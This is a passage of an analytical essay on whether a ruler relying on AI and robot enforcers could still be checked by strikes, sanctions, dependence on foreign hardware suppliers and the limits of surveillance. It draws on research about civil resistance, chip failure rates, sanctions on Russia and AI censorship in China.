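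Comparative research is mostly about whether resistance removes a regime. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and counted one as a success if it achieved its main aim within about a year of its peak. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. This standard ignores years of delay, so it counts Myanmar's strike as a failure. The data may also overstate how often resistance succeeds, because a movement that the police crush in its first week never grows large enough to count as a campaign.

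In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups took part in about 200 campaigns. Campaigns dominated by industrial workers were more likely than others to lead to democracy. This fits the idea that strikes give a movement power that marches don't, but industrial workers also tend to live in countries with other advantages, such as cities and established unions.

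Resistance has become less successful. Chenoweth's article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that non-violent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse. Chenoweth partly blames the smaller size of campaigns, which at their peak involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. In the example country, that would be a fall from 2.7 million people to 1.3 million. Chenoweth also blames better repression and the habit of relying on demonstrations, which are easy to organise online, instead of strikes. Myanmar doesn't fit that last explanation well, because opponents of the regime there organised one of the largest public-sector strikes anywhere and still didn't win.

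Myanmar's opposition lacked defectors from key units. Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police changed sides. About 2,500 of Myanmar's soldiers and police had done so by the end of August 2021, according to people who helped them. But many of the soldiers came from the navy, the air force and support units instead of the infantry, and few of the police came from the battalions that broke up protests. Strikes can encourage defection by leaving soldiers unpaid or their relatives without a doctor, but this wouldn't work on robots. Against a ruler with robot enforcers, a strike would have to cut off what the robots need.

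### The jobs an AI-dependent regime would need

Physical jobs are much less exposed to current AI than office jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) found 34 occupations, including power-line repairers and oil derrick operators, in which a language model couldn't halve the time needed for any task. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant, put nursing assistants and people who draw blood among the jobs where AI was least applicable. Both studies concern software that works with words, so they don't show how soon robots will do these jobs.

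**Grid operators and line crews.** Software has adjusted the output of power stations from second to second for decades. In 2026 AI could also forecast demand, spot faults and propose how to reroute power, while human controllers made the final decisions. A ruler willing to accept more blackouts could probably run control rooms with very few people. Line crews are harder to do without, because people have to climb poles, replace transformers and clear fallen trees. The United States has about 120,000 power-line workers, and at the same ratio the example country would have 36,000. Training one takes three or four years. If line crews left, the grid would fail gradually, first in scattered streets and districts, then perhaps across a whole region after a storm.

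**Fuel and transport workers.** The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains across Western Australia since 2018, and in 2025 the American firm Aurora began moving freight in self-driving lorries between Dallas and Houston. These routes are well suited to automation, yet people still load and inspect the vehicles, connect the fuel hoses and fix breakdowns. Stoppages cause shortages quickly because stocks are small. In September 2000, at most a few thousand British farmers and lorry drivers protested at refineries and depots, and in about a week thousands of petrol stations had run out of fuel.

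**Data-centre technicians** may have less leverage over a regime that runs on AI than they seem to, because computing tolerates their absence fairly well. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required substantial manual work by engineers. Faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 of the interruptions. If each of these had permanently disabled a chip and nobody had replaced any, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. A cooling or power failure is much more dangerous because it can stop a whole hall within minutes, and people still have to repair pumps and switchgear.

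**Medical staff.** In 2026, AI could read scans, suggest diagnoses and advise patients remotely. In Myanmar, about 500 striking health workers and others ran an online clinic for Covid patients, and software could now do much of that work. But it couldn't perform an emergency caesarean or put in a drip. Many people die in a health strike, but it threatens a ruler less directly than a power cut does, especially if he keeps military hospitals open for his own forces. It also turns people against either him or the strikers.

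**Chip-plant engineers.** In a modern plant, machines carry wafers between the tools and AI helps find the causes of defects, but engineers and technicians still install and repair the tools, and experienced ones are scarce. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona plant by a year because it lacked skilled installers, and brought in staff from Taiwan. But chips last for years, so a strike would limit the growth of a regime's computing power long before it threatened the computers the regime already had.

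### How few workers a ruler could live with

The ruler may be able to buy off the groups that matter. An extra $20,000 a year for each of the example country's 36,000 line workers would cost $720 million, less than one day's damage from the controllers' strike in the table. He could also force them to work, though a frightened worker can still work slowly or badly. Guards are much less likely to notice that an engineer has set a safety switch wrongly than that a driver has failed to deliver his load. In Myanmar, people call officials who serve the junta but sympathise with the opposition "watermelons", green outside and red inside. Independent Research Network interviewed a professor who had returned to work under threat but was secretly sending money to strikers.

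A ruler can also let services fail, as Myanmar's generals did. Their soldiers needed food, fuel and ammunition, but could keep fighting while schools and hospitals were closed. Robots would need electricity and computing, though in fairly small amounts. If the AI controlling them ran in a 100-megawatt data centre, backup generators could power it with about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, or some 18 tanker loads. If each of the 667,000 machines that could replace the example country's enforcers used half a kilowatt on average, charging them all would take about 330 megawatts, the output of one medium-sized power station. Generators could supply that with another 60 or so tanker loads a day.

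Eighty loads a day would need perhaps 40 drivers making two trips each, plus the people who run the depots, maintain the generators and refine the fuel. A few thousand well-paid, closely guarded workers might keep the machines going while the rest of the country had no power, so a general strike on the scale of 1920 might not stop such a regime.

But those few thousand workers can only keep existing machines running. Building hundreds of thousands of robots takes steel, gearboxes, chips, transport and reliable power, so it requires the cooperation of a large part of the economy. A ruler who takes power before the robots are built needs far more people to keep working than one who inherits them, and a strike during construction could delay the machines that would later make strikers easier to ignore.

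## Sanctions and dependence on foreign suppliers

Some of the people a new ruler depends on work abroad, where he can't arrest them or order them back to work. They make his AI chips, run the cloud computers he rents, write his software and produce his spare parts. Foreign governments can forbid them to supply him, and companies sometimes stop voluntarily. Some of these losses would hurt him the same day, and others only after years.

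| What the ruler buys | What happens when supply stops | When it starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud computing | The supplier closes the account, and he loses the computers and perhaps his data | Within minutes |
| Software and updates | Programs that check a licence online stop working, while others keep running with unrepaired flaws | Days for the first kind, months for the second |
| Spare parts | Machines break down one by one, and mechanics strip some to repair others | Weeks to years |
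| New chips | Existing computers keep working, but he can't add any | Years |

A ruler who expects sanctions can stockpile chips and parts before he seizes power. He can't stockpile rented computing.

### How long AI chips last

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the chip faults that interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3, which give a rough idea of how quickly a regime's computers would fail. The loss of about 9% a year mentioned earlier is based on these faults and assumes that each one destroyed a chip. At that rate, a regime that couldn't replace its chips would have about half of them left after seven years. Some of the faults were probably temporary, so the real losses may have been smaller.

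Newer data from Meta are mixed. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Chips or their main memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions listed. At the usual eight chips per server, this comes to about 3% of chips a year. But the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, which is nearly three times the rate per chip. If the mix of causes was the same, the yearly figure is again about 9%.

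*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates a much higher rate of 0.3 failures per chip per year, based on Titan, a supercomputer that ran in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same machine, but he looks only at chips in the bottom section of each cabinet, which got the coldest air. Over 95% of those chips survived three years. Titan's average also includes badly cooled chips and some that failed much earlier than expected.

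| Evidence | Loss per year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's job on 32,000 chips | 3% | 94% | 85% | about 21 years |
| Meta's Llama 3 training | 9% | 83% | 62% | about 7 years |
| Titan, as *GATE* reads it | 26% | 55% | 22% | 2.3 years |

The 21-year figure can't be taken literally, because old hardware tends to fail more often. Tom's Hardware reported a much lower claim, that busy data-centre chips last one to three years, but it came from an unnamed Google architect whom the site couldn't verify. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

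The rest of the server may be a bigger problem than the chips. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, half the hardware would fail within about three years at the lower rate and just over one year at the higher. A regime's own technicians could slow these losses, for instance by moving a working disk from a server with failed chips into one with a failed disk.

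Suppose the ruler of the example country has 100,000 AI chips and needs 30,000 to run his police and surveillance. If he loses 9% a year, he falls below 30,000 after more than 12 years, and even at Titan's rate he has four years. A ruler who owns only 20,000 when sanctions begin has too few from the first day. Sanctions on chips therefore limit the growth of a ruler's AI systems long before they limit their operation, and they do little to a ruler who took power after the data centres were built.

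### What Russia could still buy

Russia is the largest test so far of what happens to an economy when its main technology suppliers stop selling to it. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia, focusing on 50 types of goods that its weapons factories need. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the Kyiv-based KSE Institute, found that Russia's imports of these goods at first fell by well over half. By late 2022, purchases from China had begun to make up some of the loss, and China now supplies about 75% of these imports.

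Integrated circuits were harder to replace. Before the war Russia bought them mainly from the Netherlands. It seems to have stockpiled them, since those purchases rose from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021. Hong Kong then became the main source but sold far less. Pressure on a middleman can work quickly, as it did in India. India's monthly exports of one group of electronics to Russia rose from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. An American official had reportedly warned India's banks about such trade in a letter that July, and by September the exports had fallen back to $7 million.

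All these figures come from countries that report their own exports, and some of the main middlemen, such as the United Arab Emirates, don't. Risinger and colleagues say their totals are therefore too low.

Russia also paid much more for what it got. Bank of Finland researchers found that Chinese export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose in price by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). For example, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so each cost about twice as much, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. A Bank of Finland paper, *From sanctions to price surges*, treats such increases as strong evidence that sanctions restricted Russia's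 access to these goods.

But the weapons factories kept working. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* puts Russia's 2025 output at over 1.5 million drones and reports that China sent Russia 328,000 miles of fibre-optic cable in a single month. Part of the reason, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), is that missiles and drones can use ordinary chips from consumer products, which traders can buy almost anywhere. A patrol robot's motors and cameras need many of the same cheap parts, so a sanctioned ruler could probably keep getting them, though at a higher price.

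Accounts of how many computer processors reached Russia differ widely. Official customs data show imports of Intel and AMD processors falling from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, according to TechSpot. Russian dealers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* say that there is no shortage and that the customs data are inaccurate. Customs data omit smuggled processors, but dealers have a reason to reassure their customers, so the number that reached Russia in 2024 was probably higher than the customs figure and lower than the dealers suggest.

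The most advanced AI chips are harder to get, because few companies make them and other buyers compete for them. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claimed in November 2026 that deliveries of servers and powerful graphics chips to Russia had almost stopped, with single units arriving where thousands used to. Ukraine is at war with Russia and may exaggerate. In October, though, a Chinese dealer offered Russian customers 80 servers containing 640 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips, and said the servers were in Malaysia. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* values the offer at roughly $80 million at Chinese grey-market prices. WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisements, couldn't confirm that any restricted chips had reached Russia.

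The Russian bank VTB began a trial of Chinese chips in 2026, but one of its executives admitted that bringing Chinese technology into Russia on an industrial scale was difficult, according to *Даже чипы заменили на китайские*, a Ukrainian news report. Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, wants Chinese chips too. Huawei's newest chips are the most likely choice, according to Tom's Hardware, but Huawei already has enormous orders from Chinese companies.

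Other Russian companies rent computing abroad. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia spent 75 billion roubles on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, up by almost a third. Renting makes these companies more vulnerable, because chips would have lasted for years, but companies that can't buy them now depend on a service that can be cut off in an afternoon.

Russia's airline fleets have declined slowly in the same way. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support in March 2022, when Russian airlines were flying hundreds of their jets. The airlines stripped parts from some planes to repair others, and bought more through middlemen. Reuters found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached the airlines in about a year. Passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but had returned to about the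 2021 level by 2024.

Russia's newest airliners fared worst under sanctions. By late 2024 Russian airlines had grounded about half of their 66 Airbus A320neo-type jets, according to the newspaper Kommersant, mostly because they couldn't get the American engines serviced. An embargo can take far longer than that to ground a fleet. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for more than 40 years.

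### When a supplier switches off the service

Companies can cut off a customer much faster than an embargo can, but so far they have usually been slow to decide. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and seven weeks after the report, on 25 September, it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft kept working with other parts of the Israeli military.

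A government that pays well and can switch to a rival company therefore has some protection, but sanctions law could remove it by making all the rivals stop supplying that government at once. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A dictator's own courts might be less useful to him, since a foreign company with few staff or assets in his country could ignore them.

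Cutting off access to AI models works only partly, because customers find resellers. In autumn 2026 Anthropic blocked more Russian accounts, and users couldn't recover them with a Russian passport. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* reports that about 50 unofficial resellers were operating by August, up from almost none at the end of 2025. Some charge as little as a tenth of the official price and make their money by keeping customers' questions and answers. Others may secretly substitute a cheaper Chinese model. A marketing department may accept these risks, but a secret police force would be giving its list of suspects to strangers. It would be safer with a model that anyone can download and nobody can switch off, even if that model is less capable.

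Physical machines can also be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth millions of dollars from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely. A ruler who bought robots abroad would face the same risk. He could disconnect them from the internet, but then he would lose the updates that fix their faults.

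Withholding software updates seems to give a foreign government less leverage than outright disconnection. In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief says that chips the company shipped six years earlier still run at full capacity thanks to its software. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but even if it is right, a chip without new updates still runs the programs it ran before, and an AI system could probably write some of the missing fixes.

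### Whether sanctions bring rulers down

Sanctions might threaten a ruler by cutting off the money he uses to buy support, even if his machines keep working. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested this in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), using data on sanctions and authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997. Personalist rulers, who keep power in their own hands and rely on paying off supporters, were more likely to fall under sanctions, especially through coups and other irregular removals. Sanctions had no such effect on military or single-party regimes. These regimes could keep tax revenue up and spend more of it on repression and buying support, while personalist rulers relied more on foreign aid and income from natural resources.

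A junta just after a coup would fall into the less vulnerable group. Its leader becomes more vulnerable if he pushes his colleagues aside and rules alone. AI could weaken this effect by reducing the number of generals and officials he has to pay, so that he needs less money. But he would need more imported hardware, at least until his country could make its own.

Nikolay Marinov's *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005) found that economic pressure raised leaders' risk of losing office by about 28% on average across democracies and dictatorships combined. This is a modest change for a consolidating ruler. If his risk is 20% a year, it rises to about 26%, and his chance of staying in office for three years falls from 51% to 41%. Reed Wood's *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (2008) found that sanctions also tended to make governments more repressive. Governments may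 choose to sanction rulers who already look weak. Escribà-Folch and Wright corrected for this statistically, but no correction is certain to remove the resulting bias.

Many regimes that seize power never face serious sanctions. *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman, 2015) found that coups were the event most likely to provoke Western sanctions after the Cold War. But Western governments were more likely to punish vulnerable countries, those that were poor and had weak ties to the world economy. After Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, the American government avoided calling it a coup, because the law would then have required it to cut off aid.

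Africa's recent coups show how much foreign responses vary. Soldiers took power in seven countries between 2020 and 2023: Mali, Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Neighbouring states imposed a broad trade and financial embargo on only two of them, Mali and Niger. The African Union didn't even suspend Chad's membership.

The embargo on Niger was severe but had gaps. Within days of the coup in July 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS suspended trade with the country and froze its money at the regional central bank, and Nigeria cut off the electricity that met most of Niger's demand. Nigeria and Benin also closed their borders, but Niger's five other neighbours did not, and two of them, Mali and Burkina Faso, openly backed the junta. The junta held on, and ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. In March 2025 the coup leader became president for a five-year term.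 But his soldiers didn't depend on data centres or imported robots. Losing most of its electricity would have been far more dangerous for a regime that did.

### Who could sanction whom

A usurper's exposure depends on what his country makes for itself. The two countries that lead in AI have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| | Small importer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Buys abroad | Leads the world | Has its own designs, but weaker ones |
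| Making advanced chips | Buys abroad | Relies mostly on Taiwan | Makes its own, in small numbers |
| Cloud computing | Rents much of it abroad | Has most of the world's capacity | Has its own, but less |
| Robots and their parts | Buys abroad | Relies heavily on China | Makes most of the world's supply |

If Taiwan stopped supplying chips to a regime in Washington, the existing American data centres would lose capacity at the rates given above. The regime would have years to expand chip-making at home, though only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan and the Netherlands might well decide against sanctions, because they rely on the United States for military protection and their companies need American banks and design software.

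Robots would be a more urgent problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve wireless equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, and on 28 July 2026 it stopped approving new foreign-made humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile ground robots. A robot counts as American only if it is built in the country and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component cost, rising to 75% in 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*.

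If a robot's parts cost $20,000, its maker could import less than $7,000 worth, and less than $5,000 worth from 2029. Founders of American robot companies call the present threshold nearly impossible to meet, because many motors, sensors and actuators are too expensive, slow to arrive or unavailable domestically. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that employees have flown parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes going. Some American makers, such as Agility Robotics, support the ban because it protects them from cheaper Chinese rivals.

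Even Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, used the body of a Chinese Unitree robot for the humanoid design it showed other companies in June, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The ban causes little immediate loss because, as Semafor reports, Americans used Chinese robots almost entirely for entertainment and research. A regime that wanted hundreds of thousands of robots would be hurt much more by the shortage of parts.

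The FCC's ban doesn't apply to models the agency had already approved, robots people already own, or federal purchases, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). The Department of War can approve exceptions, and foreign makers can keep sending security updates to approved robots until at least January 2029. A ruler in Washington could therefore keep buying Chinese robots for federal police without changing the rule, if China would sell them.

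China has already shown that it might restrict exports of parts that robots need. In April 2025, during a trade dispute, it began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and for the strong magnets made from them. Robot motors use these magnets, and China makes about nine tenths of the world's supply. Within weeks, Musk said the restrictions were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

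The security worries behind the American ban apply even more to a dictator. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes how somebody gained remote access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. The Hacker News reports that a flaw in one model of Unitree robot dog let anyone with the right digital key take full control of it. If a ruler's robot guards were made abroad, a hostile government might not need to stop deliveries, because it could shut the robots down or turn them against him.

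A regime in China would have plenty of robots but a shortage of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei had from Chinese makers. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's that year even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied. China's access to chips also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

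That matters a great deal in a race to build the best AI but much less for controlling a population. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts. This is more than the 100 megawatts assumed earlier for running the example country's robots. One existing site could therefore provide much of the computing needed for a machine police force, even if China never imported another chip.

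The ruler of a small importing country might avoid most of these delays if either the United States or China protected him, since he wouldn't have to wait years for his own factories. But his protector could then stop his cloud service, his updates and perhaps his guards, and he couldn't dismiss it as he could a general at home. Russia has moved partway toward this kind of dependence. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* finds that even Russia's most capable private companies now build their AI on Chinese foundations.

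## Legitimacy and what surveillance cannot supply

A foreign protector can give a new ruler chips, cloud computing and even guards, but it can't make his subjects believe he has a right to rule. Sceptics argue that AI can't do this either. They say such belief grows slowly, surveillance produces only fear, and a ruler who depends on fear has to keep watching everybody.

### How legitimacy saves a ruler effort

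Taxation is a clear example of how willing compliance reduces the need for enforcement. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi describes "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which most people choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches cheating. People pay as long as they think the ruler keeps his side of the bargain and other taxpayers are paying too. The state then needs inspectors only for the minority who refuse.

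Suppose the example country has 40 million taxpayers, and pursuing each one who doesn't pay takes an inspector five hours a year. The country would need about 6,250 full-time inspectors if 5% didn't pay, and 50,000 if 40% didn't. Refusal can also spread because, on Levi's account, each person's willingness to pay depends on everyone else's.

In Levi's account, taxpayers are striking a bargain, so they may pay in return for good roads without thinking that the ruler has any right to govern. Software could also do much of the inspectors' work by comparing tax returns with bank records. AI can therefore probably replace willing compliance more easily in taxation than elsewhere.

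Truthful reporting is harder to replace. Officials who fear a ruler, or want him to promote them, have reason to send him good news. *Juking the Stats* compares the economic growth that Chinese provinces reported with their growth in electricity output and use, which attract less attention. The gap between the two widened in years when a province's leadership changed. A ruler could use AI to make the same kind of comparison for thousands of statistics at once. But once officials know he checks the electricity figures, they have reason to falsify those too.

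Legitimacy also affects how people carry out orders when nobody is watching. The tired official in Xinjiang who asked a villager one question and typed in the answer had technically followed his instructions, but an official who believed in the work might have checked properly.

Johannes Gerschewski's *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013) treats legitimation as one of three supports of an autocracy, along with repression and co-optation (here meaning bargains with elites). A ruler who is weak in one can lean more on the others, but the three affect each other. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor found in *A Dictator's Toolkit* (2014) that dictators who co-opt rivals through parties and a legislature censor the public less but imprison and torture more. They argue that co-optation brings likely opponents into state institutions, where the ruler can identify them.

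Relying on repression is expensive. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, about 12% more than its official military budget. So a state with extensive surveillance technology can still spend an enormous amount on security. The figure doesn't measure the cost of lacking legitimacy, since every government pays for ordinary policing and many Chinese people may well support their government.

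### Elections after a coup

Coup-makers often try to gain legitimacy by holding an election. *How to Sell a Coup* (Sharan Grewal and Yasser Kureshi, 2019) compared successful coups since the Second World War and found that coup-makers were more likely to hold elections after overthrowing an elected government than after overthrowing a dictator. Those who overthrow an elected government can't claim to have freed the country from a dictator, so they need some other justification.

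In a recent case, General Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon overthrew President Ali Bongo on 30 August 2023. Bongo's family had ruled since 1967, and officials had just declared him the winner of a disputed election. People celebrated the coup in the streets. Oligui Nguema promised to return power to civilians, then ran for president in April 2025 and won with 94.85% of the vote. The African Union ended Gabon's suspension the same month.

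Grewal and Kureshi's argument doesn't explain Gabon very well, because few people regarded Bongo as fairly elected. Oligui Nguema may have wanted foreign recognition, or expected to win. He got a formal mandate in under 20 months, whereas Myanmar's junta took five years to hold its election. A ruler who is popular, or at least more popular than the man he replaced, can apparently get a formal mandate quickly without AI.

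But a result of 94.85% is weak evidence of how many voters wanted the general. Some people voted for him because they admired him, and others presumably did so because they thought he would win anyway and saw no point in standing out.

### Why a ruler can't see his own support

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argues that people hide what they want when saying it openly would be too risky, which he calls preference falsification. He argues that this risk falls as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already oppose the ruler openly before that person will join in.

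Suppose the people of the example country fall into ten groups of ten million, with these thresholds: 0%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The first group protests whatever happens, so open opposition stands at 10%. The second group needs 15%, so it stays at home, as does everybody else.

Then a rise in bread prices lowers the second group's threshold from 15% to 10%. It joins, bringing opposition to 20%, which is enough for the third group to join. That brings opposition to 30%, the fourth group joins, and the process continues until opposition reaches 90%. Only one group in ten changed its mind, and only slightly, but the ruler now faces 90 million opponents instead of ten million. Nobody could have predicted this from people's public behaviour the week before.

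East Germany in 1989 is Kuran's best-known example. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In a poll the following spring, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and 5% said they had expected it.

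The Stasi did report growing discontent to the leadership before the collapse, so ignorance alone does not explain it. Moscow had also made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. The government was unwilling to shoot its citizens, and better information about what they thought might not have saved it.

Ronald Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) describes the same difficulty from the ruler's side and calls it the dictator's dilemma. A ruler can't tell whether people praise him because they like him or because they are afraid, and the more they fear him, the less he learns. Wintrobe expects him to overpay the supporters he most needs, in case they are less loyal than they seem. This makes his rule more expensive but doesn't obviously slow consolidation.

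Rulers also have ways round the dilemma. Farrell (2023) points out in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that they run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems. Pollsters can get fairly honest answers from frightened people with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support the government", and ask everyone only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, about 60% support the government, although no individual has revealed a view.

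Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, over 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, which the researchers regard as an upper limit. So preference falsification can be very large. A ruler can roughly estimate its size with just a survey, but he can't use the survey to identify his opponents or learn their thresholds.

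### What censored data does to AI

The dilemma may also apply to AI that learns from what people write. Frightened people stop writing what they think, so a model trained on their posts has few examples of real dissent to learn from and gets worse at recognising it. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. An earlier abstract of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), uses the name "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

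Yang tested the idea on censorship. According to Farrell, he took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had built, to approximate how actual censors work. He found that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a ruler needs it most. Giving the AI more posts from the same censored network hardly helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, which was uncensored, improved its accuracy significantly.

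People can hide their views from a regime by staying silent or by praising it insincerely. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese website Zhihu, describes self-censorship as a "weak" form of preference falsification, because people withhold the truth without saying anything false. Silence leaves a model without data on what people think, while insincere praise adds false data.

Accounts differ on how far foreign data solves the problem. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, writes that in simulations foreign data didn't make up for the bias, partly because people in China use coded language that rarely appears on foreign sites. Farrell stresses the improvement that foreign data brings. Both can be right if foreign data reduces the bias without eliminating it. Law adds that Chinese platforms still leave ambiguous cases to human censors.

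Yang's experiment tested whether AI could judge posts, which is a very different task from predicting who will join an uprising. Phone locations and bank transfers record what people do, and are harder to fake than posts. The language models of 2026 have also been trained on far more uncensored Chinese text than a company's own filter would have been, and can often guess a new euphemism from its context. According to *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, China's Communist Party already uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance, though this doesn't prove that they work well.

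Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't be enough to fix the problem. This is convincing for opinions people never express in any form, but less so for those they express in coded language.

The data problem should also be smallest while a new ruler is consolidating power. Someone who overthrows a democracy inherits years of posts, messages and petition signatures from people who had no reason to hide their views. His data gets worse only as they learn to keep quiet. Old posts don't show what people think of the new ruler or what they are planning now, but they give him a good start on a list of likely opponents. The

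 problem therefore looks more like a weakness of long-established dictatorships than a cause of delay in the first year.

### Fewer protests without more belief

Surveillance can reduce open opposition even if it leaves the regime with a wrong idea of what people think. The strongest evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, which found less unrest in Chinese localities that had bought more face recognition. Beraja and his colleagues used records of almost three million government purchases between 2013 and 2019, and more than 9,000 incidents of unrest from a database of news reports.

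Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects how common protests are but not how much face recognition the police own. Fine weather produced fewer extra protests in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition than it did elsewhere. The firms that won the contracts also later developed more new software for the government and for commercial customers, so unrest may indirectly have improved the tools for suppressing it.

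This is better evidence about control than Yang's experiment, because it measures events in the streets. But the incidents come from news reports, and a local government that buys cameras may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. The evidence also cannot distinguish people who have accepted the government from people who are afraid to be filmed, though that distinction may not matter for a ruler in his first year.

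Legitimacy could matter later, if discontent breaks out in many places at once. China's protests against Covid lockdowns grew over months in 2022 despite heavy censorship and surveillance, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) report in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the government relaxed its Covid rules on 7 December, then detained or pressured some of the protesters. The government had to change a major policy, but the protesters didn't come close to removing it from power.

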